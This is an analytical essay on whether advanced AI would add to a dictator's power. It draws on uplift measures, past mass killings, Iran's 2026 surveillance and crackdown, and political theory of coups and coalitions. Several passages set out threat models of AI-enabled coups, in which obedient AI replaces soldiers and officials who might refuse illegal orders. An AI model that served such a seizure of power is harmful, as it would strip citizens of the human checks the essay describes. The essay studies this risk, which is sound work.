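# What advanced AI would add to a dictator's power

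## What would it mean for AI to add to a dictator's power?

In a dictatorship, one person or a small group rules without effective limits from courts, elections or a legislature. Researchers, AI companies and human rights organisations disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) would strengthen such rulers and whether it would help new ones take power. Their dispute covers both software that police already use and machines that nobody has built yet.

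One objection to this subject is that AI would only give dictators newer equipment, since they have managed very well with armies, bombs and secret police. Totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in less than a century, by the count in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), and they did it with rifles, camps and paper files. In an interview that the Human Rights Foundation published, the questioner asked Steven Feldstein, a scholar of digital repression, why autocrats should want AI at all when the traditional means had "worked just fine". The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI* similarly concedes that people could carry out nearly all of the propaganda activities it describes without AI, and already have.

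The usual reply is that tyrants have always had enough weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its published guidance for Claude that people who seize power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that advanced AI could do the work of those who refuse. Feldstein similarly told the interviewer that from 1945 to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power in coups by rivals inside their own regimes.

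### Destroying and coercing

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. Destructive power is the ability to kill people and destroy things. Coercive power is the ability to make people obey through threats, punishment or surveillance. They overlap, since most threats need some destructive power behind them, but a ruler can have much of one and little of the other. A nuclear warhead can destroy a rebellious city, but using it would leave the ruler no city to govern, and it can't be used to collect taxes or find out who printed a leaflet.

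*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, relies on this difference. It argues that because a government already holds the monopoly on violence, AI could wreck a democracy without any advance in the "world of atoms". The danger, according to the post, is a bureaucracy that never leaks and never disobeys an illegal order.

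Formal risk assessment has focused mostly on AI's destructive power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides which model abilities to watch, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It does not track surveillance, and the Windows on Theory post calls for AI companies to track the mass analysis of people's data as they track bioweapons. Anthropic's guidance covers both destruction and control. It forbids Claude to give "serious uplift" to makers of mass-casualty weapons and, as a separate rule, to help anyone seize illegitimate and absolute control over a society.

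### Baseline and uplift

In AI safety, "uplift" means the difference between what an actor can do with a technology and what the same actor could do without it. The baseline here is what the actor could do with the best means available other than AI, so if AI only matches those means, there is no uplift. For example, a regime gets no uplift from replacing its censors with software that deletes the same posts at the same price. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses much the same test when it describes the risks that call for special rules. The model has to be more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

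OpenAI applies a "net new" test. A harm passes only if the same actor could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of, for example, 2021. Without a fixed date, each year's AI would become part of the next year's baseline, and many small additions would never count as a large one.

A ratio is another way to express the same comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing a person's performance with AI by the same person's performance with conventional tools:

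U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

A value of 1 means no gain, and a value of 5 means that the person does five times as well with AI. If the person could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues then treat U as infinite and take it as a sign of a new capability, which they think deserves the closest scrutiny.

The ratio works well for identifying novices who suddenly become dangerous, but it can mislead when applied to rulers, because a low ratio can hide a large gain in power if the ruler already runs a police state. Suppose a plotter who could read 10 intercepted letters a day reads 1,000 with AI, while a secret police force that could read 100,000 now reads 300,000. The plotter's ratio is 100 and the police force's is only 3, but the police can read 200,000 more letters a day than before, and the plotter only 990 more.

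AI also places burdens on a dictator, which can reduce the power it adds or even leave him with less than before. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how, since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to file details and self-assessments of recommendation systems that could sway public opinion, and to file again when the systems change. These filings take work to write and read. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, expects the burdens on autocrats to rise in ways they do not foresee, because even when a camera spots a dissident, a police officer still has to make the arrest and may not bother.

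### Five forms of addition

OpenAI's test mentions scale, actor and cost, which suggests that "more power" can mean several things. AI can add to a dictator's power in five ways, and an invented example of each will show how much they differ.

The simplest way AI could add to a dictator's power is by making what the regime already does cheaper. For example, a ministry that employs 3,000 translators to read an ethnic minority's letters could buy software that does the work for a tenth of the wage bill and spend the savings on prisons.

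AI may also reduce the number of people an act requires. A general planning a coup needs forty staff officers to work out the troop movements, and any of them might talk. With an AI planner, the general needs only two. The main benefit is secrecy, not the money saved on staff.

Speed can matter even when cost and numbers don't. Suppose a ruler learns on Monday of a strike that will begin on Wednesday. Clerks with telephone records would need three weeks to identify the organisers. Software could produce the same list by Monday night, while there is still time to arrest people before the strike.

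AI may also let an actor do something that only others could do before. For example, a provincial governor who employs no engineers might use AI to shut down the capital's telephone network, which the cyber units of several large states could have done years ago.

Last, AI could let a dictator do something that was impossible before. For example, a president could send ten thousand armed machines against a crowd knowing beyond doubt that none would refuse to fire, which no ruler in history has known about an army.

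OpenAI's two danger levels roughly match this distinction between old acts and new ones. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases existing risks, for instance by helping a person with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as by helping an expert create a weapon unlike any known one.

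These forms overlap, though. If reading a letter costs a thousandth of what it did, the ministry may stop choosing whose letters to read and read everybody's. Each step in that change is a saving, but the result is surveillance of a whole population, which no ministry could previously afford. It seems artificial to insist that only the price has changed.

### Would-be dictators and sitting ones

Uplift is relative to whoever receives it, and recipients start from very different positions. A would-be dictator is a person or small group seeking unchecked rule over a country, whether or not they hold office now. A sitting dictator already controls a state without effective legal or electoral checks.

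How much AI would add to a would-be dictator's power depends on what power they already have. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to use AI to seize a country. Extra force might add very little to the power of an elected president who means to abolish elections, because the president already has police, a treasury and a lawful claim on the army's obedience. A company leader with the same ambition has no soldiers, so almost any armed force would be an enormous addition.

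Obedience in ordinary offices could help the president more. The Windows on Theory post describes a hypothetical US tax agency with an AI workforce. Its leaders could open investigations into many of their political enemies, and an AI agent handling one file might be unable to tell that the person was chosen for political reasons. A human inspector reads the news outside work and may work out what the names have in common. The president could have ordered such audits before AI, so much of this power is not new, but the order would have passed through many people able to recognise its purpose and object.

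A sitting dictator starts with even more power, with informers in place and the newspapers shut or under control. The ability to audit opponents adds little for a ruler who can already jail them. AI would be most useful to such a ruler against the dangers that remain, chiefly rivals inside the regime. Measuring AI's effect from a lone plotter's starting point will therefore exaggerate what it offers a dictator, while the reverse mistake will miss most of what it offers the plotter.

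### AI in use and advanced AI

Much disagreement about AI and tyranny arises because people have different systems in mind. Face recognition and automated censorship are already in use, so researchers can study their effects. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for holding power, including the control of machines. Forethought uses a similar standard and lists weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence among the fields, along with physical work by robots able to replace soldiers. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, uses a slightly different standard in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system that is more skilled than the most capable humans and can work alone for days or weeks, but has no body and acts through a computer. Such a system could run a ministry, but whether it could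 control the streets would depend on which robots or people followed its instructions.

In late 2026 AI systems meet the standard in some fields and fall well short in others. Forethought judged in April 2025 that AI would need abilities far beyond those of the day to raise the risk of coups notably. AI has since closed much of that gap in cyber offence. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. AI is close behind in office work. The Windows on Theory post said in March 2026 that existing models were arguably at or near the level needed to automate much of a tax agency. Use has lagged behind ability, and no state has replaced its army or police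 with machines. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, also in March, that language models were probably not yet doing mission-critical work, though he expected AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in armies, governments and business within 20 years. He may have understated this use even then, since the Windows on Theory post mentions reports of AI helping people to select targets in Iran.

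### The view that AI only amplifies

Other sceptics accept that AI will be powerful but deny that it will change what politics is about. Persily (2024), a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Misunderstanding AI’s Democracy Problem* that AI amplifies the abilities of good and bad actors alike to reach "the same goals they have always had". For example, a foreign intelligence service can now produce disinformation in its target's language without staff who speak it, and a candidate short of money can make advertisements good enough to compete with a well-funded incumbent.

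Agre (2002) developed this idea for the internet in *Real-Time Politics*. He argued that people adopt a new technology to pursue goals their institutions have already given them, by methods they already know. He concluded that the internet "changes nothing on its own" but amplifies existing forces, which may then change something. Agre was responding to writers who expected networks to bring about democracy or central control because of the technology itself.

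This is a sound warning against technological prophecy, and it applies to dictators. A regime that does not care what peasants think will not start caring because software can tell it. But the claim is about goals, and it leaves open how large the amplification will be. A musket and a hydrogen bomb both serve the goal of killing one's enemies, with very different amounts of power. Agre recognized that some changes would be "the same, only more so", while others would be qualitative, as existing arrangements became untenable. One of Agre's examples is American elections. Campaigns had always tried to win over the voters in the middle, and cheaper opinion research let them aim more precisely, which pushed some contests towards a tie. In the 2000 presidential election, the margin was so thin that the errors of old voting equipment set off a political crisis, even though nobody involved had acquired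 a new goal.

Amplification doesn't have to favour the ruler, either. Agre expected some forces to grow much more than others, and Persily's poor candidate gains while an incumbent loses. If a regime's censors and the underground press both become ten times as productive, the result depends on which had been held back by a shortage of labour and which by something else, such as fear.

AI could have even the largest effects that alarmed writers describe without changing a dictator's goals. A regime might have rifles for 100,000 soldiers but only 20,000 who would obey an order to shoot. Doubling the number of rifles would not increase the number willing to use them. Replacing the other 80,000 soldiers with machines would multiply the regime's usable force by five, without changing what the ruler wants.

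## What could a dictator already do without AI?

Rulers carried out the worst mass killings of the twentieth century with rifles, hunger, paper lists and hand tools. Five well-studied cases give a baseline for judging claims about what AI would add. Historians still disagree about many of the numbers, so the table gives ranges.

| Case | Deaths | Duration | Main means | People who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
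| Holocaust | 5.1 to 6 million Jews | About four years, 1941–45 | Shooting, gas, starvation | 200,000 to 250,000 Germans and Austrians, and perhaps as many from other countries |
| Soviet terror | About 680,000 recorded executions, or 950,000 to 1.2 million with deaths in custody | Two years, 1937–38 | Arrest by quota, shooting, camps | Tens of thousands of secret police, plus ordinary police, guards and informers (no firm total) |
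| Great Leap Forward famine, China | 15 to 45 million | About four years, 1958–62 | Seizure of grain, forced labour, beatings | Probably millions of local officials and militia members (no firm total) |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1.5 to 2 million, out of about 8 million people | Under four years, 1975–79 | Overwork, starvation, execution | An army of about 70,000, plus village officials (no firm total) |
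| Rwanda | 500,000 to 800,000, or over 1 million by the government's count | About 100 days, 1994 | Machetes, clubs, guns, grenades | 175,000 to 210,000 |

The Chinese range is the widest because nobody counted the dead at the time. Demographers have to estimate how many people would have died in normal years and subtract that number from the total deaths. The famine also differs from the other cases because Mao's government did not set out to starve the peasants. It took their grain on the basis of invented harvest figures, exported more than four million tonnes of it in 1959, and punished officials who reported hunger. The historian Frank Dikötter, whose estimate of 45 million is the highest in the range, thinks that at least 2.5 million of the victims died from beatings, torture or summary killing.

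Dictatorships have carried out mass killings without advanced equipment. In July 1937 the Soviet leadership sent each region a quota of people to shoot, 75,950 in all, under secret police Order 00447. Regional officers asked for higher quotas, and by the end of 1938 they had shot about 387,000 people under that order alone. They worked with typed lists, telegrams and pistols. Radio announcers urged on the killers in Rwanda, and German officials sorted census returns with punch-card machines, but most of the killing in both genocides was done with older or simpler tools. At Treblinka, a death camp in occupied Poland, the Germans gassed people with engine exhaust.

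The killing required a great many people, though. Scott Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, estimated the figure in the table, which is about one adult Hutu man in six or seven. Dividing deaths by perpetrators gives two to five victims for each perpetrator in Rwanda and roughly ten to fifteen in the Holocaust. Gas reduced the labour needed for the killing itself, but left most of the work of rounding up and transporting the victims. At Treblinka, about 30 SS men and 100 or so guards killed some 900,000 people in little more than a year, but only because police in dozens of towns had emptied the ghettos and railway workers had run the trains.

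### Iran in January 2026

Unlike the regimes in the table, Iran's rulers had a network of cameras and databases that could identify individuals. They had expanded it after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022 and protests spread across the country. Police then moved much of their enforcement of the compulsory headscarf from street patrols to cameras and text messages.

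*Iran Rapidly Expands Surveillance Camera Network Across Cities* (Mahamad, 2025) described Iran's camera network less than four weeks before the next uprising began. Shops and restaurants had to install police-approved cameras to get a licence, and the police could obtain the recordings. Since May, building rules had required cameras in the entrances and corridors of buildings with four or more units. Tehran's municipality was trying to buy €400 million worth of cameras and related equipment from a Chinese company. The Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran’s High-Tech War on Women* describes a mobile app called Nazer that citizens use to report one another. When a user enters the number plate of a car in which they have seen an unveiled woman, the owner automatically receives a warning.

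Phones gave the Iranian state another way to identify people. *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran in 2025* (Sato, 2026), written for the United Nations, records that every SIM card had a registered owner and that intelligence agencies reportedly collected lists of social media followers in bulk.

It is less clear how much of this relied on AI. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) found from leaked contracts that Iranian agencies secretly began acquiring FindFace, a Russian face recognition program, in 2019. Its maker advertised that it could match a face in a crowd against 500 million others in less than a second. However, Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) described full face recognition as still beyond Iran's technical reach. It found that during that year's headscarf campaign,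 police in Tehran and other cities had identified women through number plates, phone data and civil registers.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. One of the leaked contracts, from 2021, covered only 200 cameras for live recognition, in a country of about 90 million people. Iran probably had good software in some places and ordinary cameras in most others.

The uprising in Iran began on 28 December 2025 as a protest over the cost of living and reached all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day the national security council reportedly told its forces to end the protests "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). The forces included special police, the Revolutionary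 Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia that the Guards command. Witnesses told the investigators that they saw these forces fire rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns into crowds, but the commander of the special police said his men had used no firearms. A source said surgeons at one hospital in Isfahan had to remove the eyes of some 450 protesters.

Sato heard that security forces in the northern city of Rasht fired on a peaceful crowd, and that many people fled into the bazaar. The bazaar caught fire, and armed men shot at people fleeing the flames. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed* stresses that the Basij mobilised in hours, whereas earlier crackdowns had taken weeks. The regime also used foreign Shia militias, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

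The shooting largely ended the protests. Observers recorded only one protest between 14 and 28 January, according to the *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026).

### How many died in Iran?

Nobody has established how many people died, and the blackout made checking hard. Salari (2026), in *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, gave a range from 3,100 to more than 30,000. The government gave the lowest figure, 3,117 deaths, and called 690 of the dead terrorists. An early count in Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression*, which included only cases the group had verified, found at least 3,428 protesters killed.

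By 15 February HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists abroad, had confirmed 7,015 deaths and was reviewing another 11,744. If all of those were confirmed, the total would be 18,759, which is within the country bulletin's estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January.

The highest death tolls rest on extrapolation and leaked documents. Fox News' *Iran regime reportedly issued nationwide shoot-to-kill orders* describes how Amir-Mobarez Parasta, a doctor in Munich, collected figures for deaths registered by hospitals in several cities, then scaled them up to allow for missing reports. He estimated about 33,130 deaths by 23 January and called this a lower bound, though not a verified count. Iran International, a broadcaster run by exiles, reported more than 36,500 deaths in two days, based on documents that it said came from sources inside Iran.

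A count of confirmed cases is almost certainly too low. One witness told the UN Human Rights Council's investigators that officials had threatened to bury the dead in unidentified places unless relatives kept quiet about the cause of death, and Sato found that many witnesses were too frightened to let their testimony appear. An extrapolation can be too high or too low, because it depends on assumptions about the hospitals that sent no data. Seven thousand therefore looks like a safe minimum, while figures above 30,000 are possible but unproven.

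If 30,000 people died in 48 hours, as Abdelilah and Métézeau report, the killing was two to three times faster than the daily average during the Rwandan genocide. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the mission later reported killings "on a massive scale in all provinces", with at least 221 children among the dead. It classed many of the violations as crimes against humanity.

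### What the cameras did

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats Iran as evidence against the idea of a perfect police state. Iran's cameras had already failed to make women cover their hair, and they did not keep millions of people at home in January. The paper attributes the regime's survival to extreme violence rather than technological control.

Cameras did not clear the streets on the decisive days, and the government's own blackout must have made some of its surveillance less useful, because a text message warning a protester to go home cannot reach a phone without service. But this doesn't show that the surveillance was worthless, since nobody can count the people who stayed indoors because they feared being identified. Gulf News describes drones that the authorities used to identify people chanting slogans inside their homes.

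Surveillance appears to have mattered more after the shooting stopped. Police went through footage from streets, shops and drones to trace protesters to their homes and workplaces, according to an activist in The Standard's *Iranian security use dragnet spanning the entire country to arrest protesters*. Researchers and rights groups also reported the use of phone location data and face recognition, according to CircleID's *Iran Expands Digital Dragnet After Crushing Protests*. By mid-February, the police and other agencies had arrested over 50,000 people, according to an estimate the UN investigators considered credible.

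AI's role is uncertain even here. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian security researcher, told Abdelilah and Métézeau that he assumed FindFace was running in January, but nobody could verify it on the ground. He said the program would suit such a campaign because police can store video during a protest, search it for faces later, and make the arrests when the streets are calm. Ordinary recordings can serve the same purpose more slowly. During the earlier protests over Amini's death, a bank's camera filmed a man handing out leaflets, and security forces used the footage to find his 13-year-old daughter at her school.

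Iran's regime had some AI surveillance, but it still needed armed men to survive a mass uprising, and it had enough of them. Iran is a poor test of what complete surveillance could do, because the regime did not have it. The case also does not show what would have happened if many of the Basij had stayed at home.

### What nuclear weapons add

The crackdown protected the regime from its own people, but Israel and the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, seven weeks after the massacres, and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

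Nuclear weapons offer a ruler some protection against foreign attack. No foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up a nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. Nobody can know whether a Libyan bomb would have kept NATO away, but other dictators could easily conclude that it would have.

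Getting other countries to obey is harder. A deterrent threat is meant to stop an opponent from doing something, such as invading, while a compellent threat is meant to make an opponent do something, such as hand over territory or withdraw its troops. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) compiled more than 200 compellent military threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states.

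Their later book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), reached the same result even for states with nuclear superiority. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for threats by states without nuclear weapons. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent.

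These figures suggest that the bomb brings no large advantage, but they don't show that it is a handicap. The nuclear states had only 10 successes, which implies about 50 threats, so a few different outcomes would have closed much of the gap.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat meant to force a concession works best when the state making it could seize what it wants anyway, or could carry out the punishment without suffering much for it. A nuclear weapon is a bad way to capture territory because it ruins the territory. Using one would also have serious consequences for the attacker, so an opponent has reason to doubt the threat.

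Other scholars, whom Sechser and Fuhrmann call nuclear coercionists, think this misses much of the bomb's influence. The chapter *Standoffs* describes their view that few disputes are worth the risk of a nuclear attack, and that a nuclear state has an advantage even if it never mentions its weapons. Some governments may therefore give in before anyone makes a threat, and a list of threats would omit those cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this omission and still found no advantage, though such concessions are hard to count.

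Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal more often got what it wanted. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, discusses it alongside Sechser and Fuhrmann's study. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, which is deterrence, so Kroenig's result is compatible with the finding that nuclear weapons do little to help a state take something new.

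In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) take a position between the two camps. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds only about 30 per cent of the time. In their theory, being able to inflict much more damage than its opponent should help a state if the two sides had not already taken their arsenals into account when they entered the crisis.

Nuclear weapons are even less useful against a ruler's own population, for the reasons Sechser and Fuhrmann give. A ruler could not use a warhead on a crowd in the capital without also hitting the government's own ministries, barracks and supporters, and protesters know this. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991, but they did not stop it from breaking up.

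Nuclear weapons can still help a dictator at home indirectly. Foreign governments will be much more reluctant to send aircraft to help rebels if the regime could respond with a nuclear strike. This leaves the ruler freer to use ordinary soldiers against the population, but the ruler still needs those soldiers to carry out the repression.

### The argument that dictators can do the same harm without AI

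The history above is the best evidence for the sceptics' claim that AI would add little to tyranny. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dictators have already committed the worst harms that people fear from tyrants with AI, and they used simple means.
2. Today's dictators have those means, or better ones.
3. A tool adds to a person's power only if it lets that person do something new, or do something old more easily.
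4. AI therefore adds little or nothing to a dictator's power.

The first premise is very strong for killing. Governments have already used rifles and hunger to approach almost any scale of murder one could name within one country. The premise is weaker for other things people fear, such as watching every citizen closely at once, which none of the five regimes in the table achieved. Those regimes often killed by category, as the Soviet Union did with its quotas, partly because they could not tell who their enemies were.

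The third premise is the idea of uplift, and it seems right. The difficulty is in the second premise. Nearly every sitting dictator has the "means" if the word refers only to weapons. But the rulers in the table also had the labour of tens of thousands of people or more, which a government cannot stockpile as it can weapons. A dictator has this part of the means only if enough people come when called and follow orders.

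A sitting dictator whose soldiers, police and secret police will shoot on command can commit mass murder without AI. Iran's rulers were in that position in January 2026. More advanced software might have saved them some time or helped them choose their victims, but they did not need it to kill thousands of people in a few days.

The argument does not apply to a ruler whose enforcers would refuse. We cannot infer from the five cases how common such rulers are, because enough people took part in each. A massacre that a dictator wanted but could not get anyone to carry out has no death toll, so it never appears in a table like the one above.

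A government at war that can present its victims as the enemy can probably find enough people to attack them without machines. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide found at least 175,000 participants in a country of about seven million people. A sceptic could argue that machines would have saved them very little trouble, and that dictators in general have seldom lacked people willing to take part. But Rwanda's organisers had an army, a militia and local officials who went from house to house calling men out. Their success is weak evidence that troops would obey a president who ordered them to fire on people much like their own families.

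The argument is weakest for somebody who does not yet rule. People who controlled a state carried out all five mass killings, and the Khmer Rouge had to win a civil war first. The tools were cheap. Rwandan importers brought in around half a million machetes in the year or so before the genocide. A plotter with money and twenty followers could have bought as many, but he could not have carried out a genocide with only twenty people to use them.

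## If dictators already have the weapons, what limits them?

For almost five centuries, political writers have argued that the need for other people's obedience limits tyrants more than any shortage of arms.

Étienne de La Boétie, a French student of about eighteen, set out the idea around 1548. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation, 1942), he asked why whole nations suffer under a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". He thought that people could free themselves without violence if they stopped obeying. They keep obeying, he argued, partly because so many of them profit. Five or six people are close to the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred, until even millions have some small reason to want the tyranny to last. He also doubted that guards kept tyrants safe, writing that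 more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than had been saved by their guards.

Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, paid more attention to the people who carry the weapons. He argued that the governed always have more force than their governors, so rulers can rely only on "opinion", meaning people's beliefs about whether a government serves their interests and has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the slave soldiers of his army, "like men, by their opinion".

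A dictator who rules by fear still needs others to act for him, because he can frighten only a few people by his own strength. Hume added that any power beyond his own strength may rest on "the presumed opinion of others". A soldier who hates the ruler may obey because he expects the other soldiers to obey, and they may be obeying for the same reason.

Hume's version is closer than La Boétie's to how dictatorships work. A regime can shoot ordinary people who withdraw their consent, but only if someone is still willing to do the shooting.

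### The crowd and the inner circle

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik divides a dictator's difficulties into two problems, controlling the masses and sharing power with the allies who help him do it. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

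These figures don't mean that dictators can ignore the public. Uprisings may be rare because regimes work hard to prevent them, and mass protests can give insiders a reason to remove a dictator. In Egypt in 2011, generals pushed out Hosni Mubarak after 18 days of mass protest, so both of Svolik's problems contributed to his fall.

Sharing power is difficult because no court can enforce a dictator's promises. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a ruler has not shared power unless he would lose something by breaking the deal. An ally who commands troops can punish him for breaking it, but could also use the troops to remove him. The ruler has a reason to weaken his allies, and they have a reason to strike before he finishes. Regimes that began as rebellions seem to share power better than most. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine attribute these regimes' durability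 to the war, in which the leader had to hand real control to his commanders. That shared history makes later promises easier to believe.

### Why a small coalition is cheap

Allies also want rewards, and selectorate theory is an attempt to work out how much a ruler must give them. It is based on the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

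*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000 to spend. Spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, they can have $100 each and will prefer the money. If the leader needs 100 supporters, each share falls to $10, and they will prefer the public good. With 50 supporters, each share is $20, so the two options are worth the same to them.

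The size of the selectorate, the pool of people from which a ruler can choose his supporters, affects how loyal those supporters are. A challenger can promise a defector anything, but once in power he may prefer other supporters. If he has W places to fill from a selectorate of S people, the defector's chance of keeping a place is W/S, so for a given W, a larger selectorate makes defecting riskier.

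A simplified version of the model shows how much money this saves a ruler. Suppose that W is 10, that the treasury takes in $1,000 a year and that supporters look ten years ahead. The ruler pays each of them g dollars a year. By emptying the treasury, a challenger could offer each of the ten $100 in his first year, after which he would pay the usual g to the people he kept. A supporter stays loyal if

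10g ≥ 100 + 9g × (W/S)

The left side is ten years' pay from the present ruler. The right side is the challenger's bribe plus nine years' pay, with the pay multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If S is also 10, nobody can replace any of the supporters, so the ruler has to pay each of them $100, which uses up the treasury. If S is 20, about $18 each is enough. If S is 1,000, the ruler can pay them just over $10 each and pocket almost $900.

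A dictator does best with a small coalition drawn from a large pool, such as a politburo of a dozen men in a party of millions. He has few people to pay, and each of them knows the dictator could easily replace him.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors later tested it on data from many countries and reported that coalition size often explained government policy better than democracy did. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2006) found a statistical error in that analysis. Democracies usually have large coalitions, and the original method attributed any effect the two might share to coalition size. In the original analysis of public spending, larger coalitions went with higher spending (a coefficient of 2.32). When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy, larger coalitions went with lower spending (−4.47).

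This seriously weakens the theory's claims about public goods. It matters less for the claim that replaceable supporters stay loyal, because a regression on government spending can't confirm or refute that.

### An army strong enough to protect the ruler

Some members of the coalition command troops, which makes them more dangerous to the ruler than a minister who only wants money. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Rulers have tried to solve it in many ways. Saddam Hussein staffed Iraq's security services heavily from his own Sunni Arab minority, and other dictators maintain a second armed force to balance the first. Some are said to choose loyal officers over more competent ones. La Boétie had already noticed that bad kings hired foreign soldiers because they did not dare to arm people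 they had wronged. Iran's use of foreign Shia militias in January 2026 may have had a similar motive.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual statement of the problem overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. Suppose that full power is worth 1 to a general and his present post is worth 0.5. A coup would succeed three times in four and would reduce his payoff by 0.1 whether or not it succeeded. Whether or not he rebels, the army must still defeat an outside enemy, which it does with probability q, and neither power nor his post is worth anything to him if it loses. Loyalty is then worth 0.5q to him, and a coup is worth 0.75q − 0.1. He gains from rebelling only if q is above 0.4, so he rebels when the enemy is weak but stays loyal when the enemy will probably win.

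In their model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the army loyal, though sometimes only by making it less effective. The dilemma returns when the generals know more about the threat than the ruler does. He may then pay for an army large enough to fight a major war even though its commanders know no such war is coming.

Generals can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) points out that an army can stay in its barracks while a crowd takes the palace. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to fight for the old one. Paine expects such an army to defend the ruler only against radical movements that threaten everyone at the top. This may partly explain why Iran's Revolutionary Guards fought so hard in January 2026, since they could expect little mercy from a new government.

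### Coups and what soldiers expect of one another

Even a general who has decided to rebel needs other units to join him or stay out of the way. For *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He saw coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejected the idea that they are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins.

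In a coup, soldiers on both sides belong to the same army and usually want to avoid a civil war, so most try to join the side they expect to win. Suppose nine-tenths of an army prefers the ruler, but no unit knows what the others think. Plotters with the remaining tenth seize the radio station and a few ministries, then announce that the senior generals have joined them. If nobody contradicts them, each unit may conclude that the others have joined the coup, and join it too.

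On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, describes another similar trick from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and watch whether anybody objects. Davidson also argues that AI could reduce the number of people plotters need.

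In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) argues that Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology and civilians. During the plot against Hitler in July 1944, assurances that the whole army had joined influenced many officers, as Singh would predict. But both sides assumed that soldiers who admired Hitler would not turn on him while he lived, and the plot collapsed once Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replied through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

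These cases refine Singh's theory more than they refute it. Devotion to Hitler mattered partly because each officer knew the others would take it into account. The Turkish case weakens Singh's advice about broadcasting, because a rebel can no longer silence everyone else by seizing one studio.

### Defection in popular uprisings

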